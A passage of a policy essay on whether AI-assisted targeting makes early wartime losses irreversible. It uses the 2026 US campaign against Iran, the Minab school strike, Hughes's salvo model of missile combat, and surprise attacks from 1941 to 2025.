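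These are the militaries' own counts, and outsiders can confirm only a fraction of them. Bloomberg's *Iranian Retaliation Widens as Conflict Escalates Across Gulf* (2026) used data from ACLED, an organization that records conflict events. By March 13, ACLED had documented 1,879 US and Israeli hits, only 218 of them American, while US Central Command was claiming about 6,000 targets. That gap is very large, but many strikes probably never reached any public source because Iran had shut down its internet, and one recorded event may cover several targets.

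Even with that uncertainty, the pace of strikes on Iran was unusual. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by a British group that monitors civilian casualties, found that the first days brought more targets per day than any other US or Israeli campaign in recent decades. The two countries claimed about 4,000 targets in four days. According to the television station WDEF, which reported Airwars' figures, that is more than the US-led coalition hit in its first six months of bombing the Islamic State group. Israel claimed 1,600 targets on its opening day in Lebanon in 2024, which may have been comparable.

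### How much of the pace came from AI

Stanley told a conference that the campaign used Maven to conduct its strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days", Breaking Defense reported. In a sworn declaration, he also said that the military used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Officials have not said how many of those targets US forces would have hit without Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

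AI was probably not the main cause of the first day's total. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless most of that work was prioritizing, so the software may well have sorted a list that people had been compiling for months or years.

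The United States had also assembled a very large force. Israel National News reported that Cooper counted more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft, two aircraft carriers and bombers. Over the first 29 days, CENTCOM recorded more than 11,000 combat flights and more than 11,000 targets, or about one flight per target. Ships and ground launchers hit some of those targets, and some flights must have dropped nothing, but the match suggests that the number of targets hit depended a lot on the number of aircraft in the air.

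A comparison with 2003 also limits how much of the speedup can be attributed to AI. Cooper described the first day as nearly "double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq invasion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If scale means targets, US forces could hit about 500 in a day in 2003, long before Maven existed. But CSIS describes 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven, which would put the old limit at about 100. The two accounts conflict if both refer to strikes, but both could be right if the tenfold figure refers to what a staff of fixed size can process and US forces in 2003 reached 500 by using more people.

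US forces in Iran were probably short of aircraft, munitions or targets worth hitting long before they were short of target folders. Breaking Defense reported that classified use of Maven grew by 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign, but the number of new targets per day fell. If AI had determined the pace of strikes, their number should have risen as the staff learned to use it. A book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite puts the program's capacity at 5,000 targets in a day, and US forces never came near that.

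AI most likely mattered more after the first few days. By then the planners had worked through part of the prepared target list and had to assess damage, find targets that had moved, and decide what to hit again. Klare reports that American officials value Maven for this work because reselecting targets quickly keeps the enemy from rebuilding. That bears on whether military AI removes the chance to recover from early losses, but it is the officials' view of their own tool, and Iran kept firing missiles while the Americans were reselecting targets.

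### What still takes three days

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe each stage of the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process for planning American air strikes. Commanders spend the first 12 hours turning general guidance into objectives. Staff then spend 24 hours developing and ranking targets, and they close the list 36 hours before the first aircraft takes off. Meanwhile, planners choose a weapon for each target and then fit aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers into one schedule. They spend six more hours writing the air tasking order, which gives every flight its route, call sign, radio frequency and refueling time. They issue it 12 hours before the day's flying begins.

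The targeting process dates from the Vietnam War. In 2003 it frustrated General Tommy Franks, who wanted to hit a couple of dozen known targets the next day but had to wait three or four days. Either Mikolic-Torreira or Probasco witnessed this, though the text doesn't specify which. There is a faster process for unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft are on call for it.

Software could speed up much of this. The scheduling stage resembles the problem that parcel companies solve every day, and the two analysts think it might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Writing the order could become nearly automatic. The analysts doubt that AI can reliably choose weapons or plan a mission's tactics, tasks that still need experienced people.

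The 72-hour timeline also puts a rough limit on how much time AI could save. If software instantly did everything between the objectives and the finished order, the cycle would be 48 hours shorter. The first 12 hours and the last 12 would remain, so it would still take a day unless commanders and air crews also worked faster. Cutting the cycle from three days to one would matter a great deal to a general, but that is three times faster, while the advertised gain on single steps is from hours to seconds.

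In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco knew of no AI system that managed the whole targeting cycle. If planners in the Iran war followed the standard timetable, they had closed the first day's target list a day and a half before the war began and had started the lists for the second and third days. The record pace of the first 72 hours was therefore probably due more to prewar planning than to anything the software did after the war began.

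The main obstacle to a faster targeting cycle is access to data. Much of the data the software would need is in slides and spreadsheets that units keep in their own formats. Staff at different headquarters often have to edit separate copies of the target list because of classification rules and poor connections. If staff move a building to the no-strike list in only one copy, someone working from another copy may bomb it.

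Ammunition is another limit. Suppose an artillery unit has 600 rounds and uses one per target. At 30 targets an hour it can fire for 20 hours, but at 80 an hour it runs out after seven and a half. The Army's supply reports cover up to the next 72 hours and have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff still place the orders by hand. Croxton reported that the war also revealed the Pentagon's need for a better way to plan over 90 days.

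Human verification is the step that planners could most easily hurry. If a cell of 20 people reached the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, and each person handled a separate share, every decision would get 72 seconds. That may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but it isn't enough for harder questions. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes British practice, in which a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose help a peace settlement will need. No database contains the answer to the policy adviser's question. Summers thinks Western militaries can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, and he wants them to redesign it, starting with an agreement on which judgments people must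 make.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that commanders who see software move information in seconds will underestimate how long people need to judge it and cut the time and staff for doing so. They also warn that automation bias may lead officers to check less.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A U.S. Senate letter (2026) gives a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

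*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault for the strike on the school. The school shares a block with buildings that the Revolutionary Guard's navy uses, and was once part of the same compound. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the navy's buildings as a lawful target. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the school from those buildings and the school had its own entrance. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the military with intelligence on targets, apparently missed the change.

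One analyst did notice and flagged the site in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon's own target-development platform also displayed alerts that the intelligence was old and needed checking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

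It is still unclear what part AI played in the strike. Klare reports that officials blamed human error in wartime and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. But Klare also writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list that nobody had supervised adequately. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports the view that the language model was not responsible, but that fast, software-driven targeting turned an old database error into a strike. A 2026 commentary in Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps.

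The published facts fit the middle position best. The faulty entry was years older than Claude, so the model can't have invented the target. Software that helps a staff prepare 1,000 targets for one day leaves less time to check each one, unless the number of checkers also grows. But the system also produced the right warning, and people overrode it. David Deptula, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. People were in control at Minab, according to the available accounts, so human control was not enough to save the school.

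The United States chose the date of the attack, and the school in Minab could not move, so another day of checking would probably have done the campaign little harm. Minab is therefore good evidence that fast targeting can displace verification on the attacker's side, but it is little evidence about whether AI takes time away from leaders who are under attack.

The military has not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July. Cohen reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally also have reviewed all the relevant imagery, but that nobody had ordered this by early July. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace the agency's review. The Associated Press (2026) noted the same month that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. In September,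 Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation, but Press TV is Iranian state media and its account needs independent confirmation.

Witnesses told Congress at the September 16 hearing that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The military says publicly that human approval is the safeguard, and Cooper wrote in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. On Minab, the Pentagon told CNN in July only that the investigation was continuing. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The witnesses did not deny that a person approves each strike, but they doubted that the approval means much when the person has so little time and no independent information.

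### Why AI might make wars longer

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave a more general account of these bottlenecks in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. When something becomes easier to produce, the things people use with it become more valuable, so easier prediction raises the value of data and of the judgment to decide which outcomes matter and which mistakes are worst.

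Reliable data and clear judgment are scarce in war. The enemy hides, moves and lies, so data from last month may be misleading, and governments often disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to need more people and more complicated organizations to supply data and judgment. They also expect the enemy to attack that data and judgment, for example with decoys, false data, or provocations that divide an alliance over what to do next. The resulting war would be full of uncertainty and friction rather than a quick, decisive fight between robots, and it could easily last longer than a war without AI.

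Parts of this look right. Minab was a failure of data and judgment in a campaign with plenty of processing power. In Ukraine, where both sides have had years to adapt, one interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. The Iran campaign also lasted more than five weeks despite its record first day. But its length can't show that AI prolonged it, since the same war might have taken even longer without AI.

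Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft battle plans, and software now does some work that looked like judgment in 2022. Their argument still holds up reasonably well, because someone has to decide how many civilian deaths destroying a radar is worth. It is weaker for the first hours of a war. An attacker can collect data for years in peacetime, settle the hard questions in advance, and use all of it before the defender has moved a launcher or put out a decoy. Friction builds up later, once the prepared target list runs out and the defender has started to adapt, which is too late to help the defender if the opening blow has already decided the war.

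## When an opening strike decides the outcome

An opening strike can decide a battle while much of the defender's force is still intact. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, explained how with a small model of combat between missile ships. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) treats a fight as an exchange of salvos, in which each side fires many missiles at once. The report does not discuss AI, but it gives a central place to scouting (finding and targeting the enemy's ships), which is where AI could matter most.

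### The salvo model

Suppose that fleet A fires at fleet B. In a simplified version of Hughes's equation:

Units of B lost = (*s* × *p* × A − *q* × B) / *h*

A and B are the numbers of ships on each side. Each A ship can land *p* missiles on the enemy if nothing stops them, and *s* is the share of that striking power that A's scouting lets it use. The value of *s* is 1 if A knows where every enemy ship is and aims perfectly, and 0 if A cannot locate any of them. Each B ship can stop *q* missiles and takes *h* hits to disable. If the result is negative, B loses nothing. If the result is larger than B, B loses its whole fleet and A has wasted some missiles.

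Most of the model's odd behavior comes from subtracting the number of missiles the defenders can stop from the number that arrive. Hughes assumed that defenders stop every missile up to that limit and that every missile beyond it hits. A fleet may therefore be unharmed by 12 missiles but have half its ships disabled by 18.

By contrast, ships firing guns continuously wear each other down. Hughes compared gunfire with air strikes using an example of three aircraft carriers against two, where each carrier's planes can disable one enemy carrier. If the carriers fought like gunships, the larger side would win, losing only about three-quarters of one ship. If both sides launch air strikes at the same time, the larger side still wins but loses two carriers. If the smaller side strikes first, the larger side has one carrier left and can no longer win.

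### The reply disappears before the fleet does

In this example, fleets A and B each have six ships, with *p* = 4, *q* = 2 and *h* = 2. A fires first, and B replies with whatever it has left. The example favors B by assuming that its scouting is perfect.

| A's scouting (*s*) | B's ships lost | B's ships left | A's ships lost to B's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
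| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At *s* = 0.6, A gets 14.4 of a possible 24 missiles on target, and B stops 12 of them. The other 2.4 disable 1.2 of B's ships, where a fraction of a ship stands for partial damage. B's remaining 4.8 ships fire 19.2 missiles. A stops 12, and the other 7.2 disable 3.6 of A's ships.

At *s* = 0.75, B loses three ships. The other three are undamaged and fire all 12 of their missiles, but A can stop exactly 12, so B can no longer damage A even though it still has half its fleet.

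The reply disappears so early because B's surviving ships must overwhelm the defenses of A's undamaged fleet. Each ship B loses removes four missiles from the reply, which saves two of A's ships.

Improving A's scouting from 0.6 to 0.75 therefore cuts its losses from more than half its fleet to nothing. An equal improvement from 0.3 to 0.45 would gain A nothing, because B could still stop every missile. Above 0.75, better scouting lets A destroy more of B's ships but doesn't make A safer. So a modest improvement from AI could be decisive or worthless, depending on how well matched the two sides were before. Hughes found this sensitivity in his own calculations and concluded that the danger of such instability grows as a force's firepower increases relative to the number of hits it can take.

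AI might raise *s* even if the fleet knows no more before it fires. CIMSEC (2024), a publisher of writing on naval strategy, described anti-ship missiles that search together around an enemy ship's last known position and find the ship on their own. A fleet with such missiles could fire sooner because it would need less information first.

Surprise reduces the defensive term in the subtraction. In a fuller version of the model, Hughes multiplied *q* by a number between 0 and 1 that represents how alert the defenders are. If surprise halves B's defenses in the example, B loses 4.2 ships even at *s* = 0.6, and its reply does no damage. Hughes wrote that a surprise attack in this kind of warfare is "likely to be fatal".

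Warning time can affect whether a fleet recovers from an opening strike. A minute or two of tactical warning is too short for a cabinet meeting, but it may be enough for a crew to switch on its defenses, leaving the fleet able to fire back. AI that detects an attack sooner would help the defender, even if its political leaders had no time to decide anything.

### Dispersal, decoys and reinforcements

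B could split its fleet into two groups of three, too far apart to protect each other. Suppose A finds one group and fires everything at it. At *s* = 1, B saves three ships that it would have lost by staying together. At *s* = 0.6, splitting the fleet leaves B worse off, because the three ships under attack can stop only six missiles and are all disabled, and the other three can't get through A's defenses. If B had stayed together, it would have lost 1.2 ships and disabled 3.6 of A's. Dispersal works much better if it also makes the ships harder to find.

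Cowden, a retired US Navy captain, ran a similar exercise in *Distributed Maritime Operations* with six ships a side, eight missiles per ship and stronger defenses. He found that a divided fleet came out ahead only when the enemy saw and attacked just one of the groups and both groups fired together before the enemy's missiles landed. He credits that result to good scouting and screening, not to the dispersal itself. In the example above, such a joint salvo would disable all six of A's ships, but it requires a working link between the groups, which A may be able to jam.

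Decoys protect more ships when they act earlier. Suppose that at *s* = 0.75 they draw off a third of A's 18 missiles before B's gunners start shooting. B can stop exactly the 12 that remain, so it loses no ships and its reply disables all of A's. If the decoys instead draw off a third of the missiles that have already got past the gunners, four still hit. B loses two ships, and its four surviving ships disable only two of A's. In Cowden's version, letting each ship decoy one more missile halves the damage. AI could help the defender make better decoys or help the attacker see through them.

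B's recovery depends on whether reinforcements arrive before A's next salvo. After the strike at *s* = 0.75, B has three ships left, too few to hurt A. With one reinforcement, B can disable two of A's ships, and with three it can disable all six. But if A fires again before any arrive, B's three ships can stop only six of 18 missiles, and B loses all three. A may not be able to fire again that soon. Cowden notes that crews cannot reload many anti-ship missiles quickly, or at sea at all, while they can often replenish short-range defenses between attacks.

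Extra ships help even more if they are present from the start. With eight ships instead of six, B would lose only one at *s* = 0.75, and the remaining seven could disable all of A. Hughes found that having more ships was the only advantage that helped consistently. To match a fleet twice as large, each ship in the smaller fleet would need twice the striking power, twice the defenses and twice the ability to absorb hits.

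### A lost battle and a lost war

Hughes intended the model for comparing ship designs and thought it could not predict a battle. He described a test by another naval officer, Thomas Beall, who applied simple models of this kind to 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the results fairly well once Beall entered who had fired at whom and how often they had hit, but nobody could have known this beforehand. Cowden makes the same point with two cases from the Second World War. Six bombs sank four carriers at Midway, whereas five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink the destroyer *Laffey* off Okinawa.

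This uncertainty should worry an attacker more than a defender. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites Hughes's observation that people consistently overestimate weapons before using them in war. An admiral who expects *s* = 0.75 and gets 0.6 loses 3.6 of his six ships instead of none. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, thinks the naval rule of striking effectively first now applies to all warfare and that AI will help armies follow it. But he warns that equations can't capture leadership, morale or the enemy's will to fight.

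Hughes gave the example of the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where German torpedo boats fired a salvo that hit nothing and would count as zero in the model. But the British commander saw the torpedoes coming and turned his battleships away, and the German fleet escaped.

The model counts ships put out of action. Hughes estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it. The difference hardly matters in the hour after the strike, but a disabled ship may be back in service in six months if its owner still has a dockyard.

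Whether the war lasts six months depends on things the model leaves out: territory to occupy, factories, allies who might send replacements or demand a ceasefire, and what the two governments want. A country that has lost the ability to strike back today may be able to build another fleet, or it may decide that the disputed islands aren't worth one. Two surprise attacks from long before military AI had opposite results for these reasons.

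### Egypt in 1967 and the United States in 1941

On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israel sent about 200 aircraft to attack Egypt's air bases and kept only a dozen fighters at home. The pilots cratered the runways so that nothing could take off, then destroyed the planes parked in the open. By the end of the day Egypt had lost close to 300 aircraft, most of its air force.

Egypt's leaders had three weeks to think before Israel attacked. The crisis began when Egypt moved its army into the Sinai peninsula, and it escalated when Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. But tactical warning failed. A Jordanian radar station reportedly detected the Israeli planes and sent a coded warning, but the Egyptians couldn't read it because they had just changed their codes.

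The Egyptian army in the Sinai, roughly 100,000 men, was mostly intact that morning. But Israeli tanks were already crossing the border, and the Egyptian troops had to fight in open desert with almost no air cover. On June 6 their high command ordered a general retreat, and on June 8 Egypt accepted a ceasefire, with Israel in control of the Sinai. As in the salvo example, Egypt lost its ability to reply effectively well before its army was defeated.

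Egypt recovered, but too late to change the outcome of the war, which had lasted six days. The Soviet Union sent new aircraft, Egyptian missile boats sank an Israeli destroyer in October 1967, and in 1973 the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal in a surprise attack of its own.

The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, looked just as successful on the day. About 350 aircraft from six carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships in the harbor and killed some 2,400 people. Here too the defenders failed to act on tactical warning. A radar crew on Oahu detected the planes almost an hour before the attack, but the officer who received the report assumed they were American bombers due to arrive that morning. Six months later, at Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor.

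Luck accounts for some of the difference. The American carriers were away from Pearl Harbor that day, so the most useful part of the fleet survived. The Japanese also left the fuel tanks and repair yards almost untouched. Most of the battleships sank in shallow water next to a dockyard, and six of the eight eventually returned to service, whereas the aircraft that burned on Egyptian runways could not be repaired.

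Distance mattered at least as much. Israel's army could exploit the air strike within hours because the enemy was across the border. Japan had no army ready to land in Hawaii, thousands of miles from home, but it did have one ready to land in the Philippines. Hours after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft caught much of the American air force in the Philippines on the ground. Japanese troops then invaded, and the last large American and Filipino forces surrendered in the spring of 1942. The United States suffered both surprises within a day, and failed to recover in the place where Japan could follow up on land.

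The United States also had time to build replacements for what it lost. Congress had approved a huge naval expansion in 1940, so many of the replacement ships were on order before Japan attacked. Egypt had to get its replacements from another country, and they arrived after the ceasefire. Israel also needed Egypt to be helpless for only a few days, while Japan needed the Americans to give up and accept its conquests in Asia. Japan's attack made them far less willing to do that.

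In 1941, Japan knew that the American carriers had left Pearl Harbor but not where they were. Software that found them might have let Japan sink them, which would probably have delayed the American recovery by a year or more. But the shipyards on the American mainland would still have been out of range. In 1967, Israel already knew where the airfields were, so AI could have added little. AI therefore seems most likely to make an early loss permanent when the attacker is close, wants something it can seize quickly, and lacks only the information to hit the right targets.

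### Chinese writing on striking first

China calls its military strategy "active defense", but Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, describe a strong offensive component that includes first strikes and possibly preemption, meaning an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. They surveyed 52 articles that Chinese state, party and military outlets published between 2017 and 2020. The articles' writers expected AI to speed up everything from gathering intelligence to making decisions, and some concluded that this would make first strikes easier. Some also thought war would become more likely, because losing robots is easier to accept than losing soldiers and because robots might give a weaker country a chance against a stronger one.

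The idea that an opening strike can decide the outcome is most explicit in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rong and Hu teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They expect artificial general intelligence, which the newspaper's editor describes as AI on a par with human intelligence, to make autonomous weapons fast, numerous and hard to stop. They write that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first" (English translation), which upsets the balance between attack and defense and raises the risk of war. They add that when the two sides are very unequal, the weaker one may never get a chance to act.

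This is an extreme version of the recovery claim, and Rong and Hu do not support it with a model, an experiment or an example from a war. In terms of the salvo equation, they assume that AI will raise *s* much more than *q*. This could be true, but AI could also make defenders better at shooting down missiles, which would shrink the advantage of firing first. They also warn that a military with better intelligence may become overconfident and gamble, and that AI must remain under human control.

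The PLA's procurement requests show more directly what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reviewed requests that included decision-support systems for choosing targets and systems that would use public data for strategic decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers and found that the PLA mainly wants AI to strengthen its kill chains. Faster targeting would help in defense as well as in an opening strike, so neither finding shows that China plans to strike first.

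Many Chinese officers also see how an AI-assisted strike could fail. Wang and colleagues report a growing recognition that tying systems together with AI gives an enemy new weak points. The articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey name several, including power supplies, command centers, networks and data that could be corrupted. If an attacker depends on all of these, *s* may drop just when the enemy starts to interfere with them.

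The Iran campaign seems to have increased enthusiasm for military AI. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a *PLA Daily* commentary called the campaign a turning point for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

It is hard to know how closely Chinese commanders follow any of this writing. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* cautions that it is almost impossible to gauge how much even *The Science of Military Strategy*, a leading Chinese textbook series, influences the PLA's leaders. A newspaper essay is weaker evidence of their thinking than a textbook. In 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA did not yet have an official view of AI in war.

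### Russia's "initial period of war"

Russian officers have studied the "initial period of war" as a subject in its own right since at least the early 1900s (McDermott and Bartles, 2022, *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War*). The term generally refers to the decisive operations of the first few days, which set the conditions for what follows.

Russia's strategy is also called active defense. According to CNA (2021), an American research organization, it combines preemptive measures with operations meant to deny the enemy a decisive victory in the initial period of a war, so that Russia can end the war on acceptable terms. RAND's *Russian Military Strategy*, based on research from 2021, found that Russia's plans for this period emphasized preemption, to reduce or destroy NATO's ability to attack from the air and to keep fighting. It found little evidence that Russia was preparing for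 a war of attrition.

CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described Russians who doubted that they could absorb a first strike by the United States or NATO, or ever regain the initiative, and who might have few ways to retaliate afterward. It warned that a Russian doctrine of preemption would leave officials on all sides too little time to find out whether an attack was coming. In this account, the belief that early losses are permanent shortens decision time even without faster missiles or software.

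Russia wanted a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the war became one of attrition. Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025) read the main Russian military journals and concluded that Russian theorists' basic ideas about the opening strike had hardly changed. Most of the Russian writers blamed the failure on poor planning and unexpectedly large Western support for Ukraine. They looked to AI, better drones and new tactics to make the old concepts work next time, an attitude that Petersen and colleagues call "a peculiar mixture of confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

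Preemption is still part of the discussion. The Moscow Times' *Russia Floats Pre-Emptive ‘Intimidation’ Strike to Counter U.S. Strategy* (2026) describes a military journal article in which academics of the Russian Aerospace Forces propose a preemptive strike with crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They regard the American plan to combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces as an existential threat. Their proposal is not government policy.

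Petersen and colleagues warn that although Russia's approach failed in Ukraine, in five years a Russian military much like that of 2025 could still reach its goals in a war with more limited aims, for example in the Baltic region. The Baltic states are small and border Russia, so an attacker there could follow up an opening strike on land within hours, as Israel did in the Sinai. They also belong to NATO, whose factories and reinforcements are mostly far away, and Russia would have to take what it wanted before help arrived.

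## What struck states could still do after the opening attack

Russia planned for its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to last only days. Early on February 24, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. About an hour later, Russia fired missiles at air bases, radars and command posts across the country, and its troops crossed the border from the north, east and south.

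In the first 48 hours of the invasion, Ukraine lost much of its fixed air-defense network, the site of the Chernobyl nuclear plant and a wide strip of the south, where Russian columns from Crimea advanced quickly. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that Russia attacked three-quarters of Ukraine's static defense sites in those two days. But many of the missiles hit places that Ukraine had already emptied. The United States had warned publicly of an invasion for weeks, and shortly before it began Ukraine moved aircraft, mobile missile launchers and ammunition away from their usual places. A warning that came only once the attack was under way could not have saved these forces, because moving a whole air-defense force takes far longer than a missile's flight.

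Ukraine mounted its first organized response the same day. Russian helicopters landed a few hundred paratroopers at Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, so transport planes could bring in more troops to seize the capital. Ukrainian forces shelled the airport and counterattacked within hours, and the planes never landed. On February 25 Ukraine hit an air base inside Russia with a ballistic missile. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv and kept broadcasting, so it was clear who was in charge.

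Ukraine kept fighting back for weeks after the opening attack. The Russian columns north of Kyiv ran short of fuel and drove into ambushes, and Ukraine's surviving air defenses stopped Russian aircraft from bombing freely. By early April Russia had withdrawn from the whole Kyiv region.

Ukraine depended heavily on other countries to rebuild. Starlink satellite terminals replaced some of the lost communications within days, and Western governments sent artillery, ammunition and money, mostly overland through Poland. Ukraine also mobilized hundreds of thousands of people. That autumn it retook the city of Kherson and most of the Kharkiv region, and it was still fighting more than three years later. Ukraine recovered as a state and as an army, but it did not get back most of the southern land it lost in the first weeks.

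There is no public evidence that Russia used AI to plan the opening attack, so Ukraine's survival can't show that a state would recover from an AI-assisted attack.

AI entered the war later, and at first mainly on the defender's side. In 2022 American officers in Germany used Maven to help find Russian targets and passed the locations to Ukraine. Ukrainian developers then put image-recognition software into small attack drones. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

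Russia built similar drones, and by 2024 both armies could find and hit vehicles many kilometers behind the front, so neither could easily gather enough armor in one place to break through. This helped Ukraine hold its remaining territory, and Russia the territory it had taken. If AI-assisted drones favor whoever already holds the ground, they make land lost in the first week harder to recover, though they also make the remaining land easier to defend. Minefields and shortages of shells and soldiers also slowed the front, so the drones' software explains at most part of the slowdown.

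### Iran after June 13, 2025

Iran was in nuclear talks with the United States when Israel attacked at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on June 13, 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* describes five waves of strikes in under three and a half hours. About 200 fighters dropped more than 330 weapons on over 100 targets, including air defenses, nuclear sites and missile bases. By the afternoon of June 14, the Israeli military claimed to have hit more than 150 targets.

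The strikes killed Iran's three most senior officers: Mohammad Bagheri, chief of the armed forces' general staff; Hossein Salami, commander of the Revolutionary Guards; and Gholam-Ali Rashid, head of the wartime headquarters. They also killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the branch of the Guards that operates Iran's long-range missiles, and the heads of its missile, drone and air-defense commands. According to AFP's *Israel says killed most of Iran Guards' air force leadership* (2025), Hajizadeh and his senior colleagues had gathered in an underground command center. Israel deliberately spared Iran's political leaders.

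Israeli officers have said that AI helped them sift intelligence about the people and sites to attack. Israel had also planned for months and had agents inside Iran, who had smuggled in drones and hidden them. Nobody has published anything that separates the software's contribution from the agents'.

Cicurel (2025) writes in *Shielded by Fire* that Iran had intended to answer with 500 to 1,000 ballistic missiles. It sent 100 drones instead, and the first large wave of missiles came 18 hours after the attack began. Cicurel works for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which favors close military ties between the United States and Israel. But the Institute for the Study of War (2025) also reports the 18-hour gap, and adds that Iran had by then replaced the dead commanders with other experienced officers.

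Over 12 days Iran fired 574 missiles and more than 1,000 drones. Most of the missiles came early. Cicurel's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025) describes 12 waves of roughly 20 to 33 missiles each on the first three nights. Iran then mixed waves of one to three missiles with larger ones of 15 to 25, and in the last two days it launched only one or two at a time.

The smaller waves did more damage per missile. On June 22, 37 percent of Iran's missiles hit populated areas, and defenders intercepted 83 percent of threatening missiles after June 18, down from at least 90 percent early in the war. In the salvo model, smaller waves should do less damage per missile, because defenders can stop every missile up to a fixed limit. But Iran had switched to heavier missiles and cluster warheads, and spread its attacks over more of the day. Its ability to hurt Israel therefore fell less than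 its rate of fire.

The attackers were also using up their interceptors. Cicurel estimates that US forces fired over 150 from THAAD, their high-altitude missile defense system, about a quarter of the American stock. Replacing them would take around a year and a half even if the manufacturer sent every new one to the United States. By the ceasefire on June 24, Israeli officials also wanted to stop, because they had hit most of the targets on their list and the costs were rising.

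### Launchers or commanders

Analysts disagree about why Iran's reply was so weak. According to Fortune (2025), the Institute for the Study of War attributed the weakness to Israel's destruction of the launchers and silos that Iran had planned to use. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) calls this plausible but argues that the deaths of so many generals also threw the command structure into chaos.

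The launcher explanation is weakest for the first 18 hours. Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025) reports that Israel claimed to have hit 120 launchers, a third of the total, by the fourth day. That would have left Iran with about 240, and it presumably had more on the first day. Iran fired no missiles that first morning, though it could in principle have fired a couple of hundred.

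The better explanation for the delay seems to be that the men who would have organized the salvo had just died together in a bunker. There are other possible reasons. Many surviving launchers may have been stuck in tunnels or unable to come out safely. Crews with Israeli aircraft overhead also had good reason to wait for darkness, and the 18-hour delay lasted from 3 a.m. to 9 p.m.

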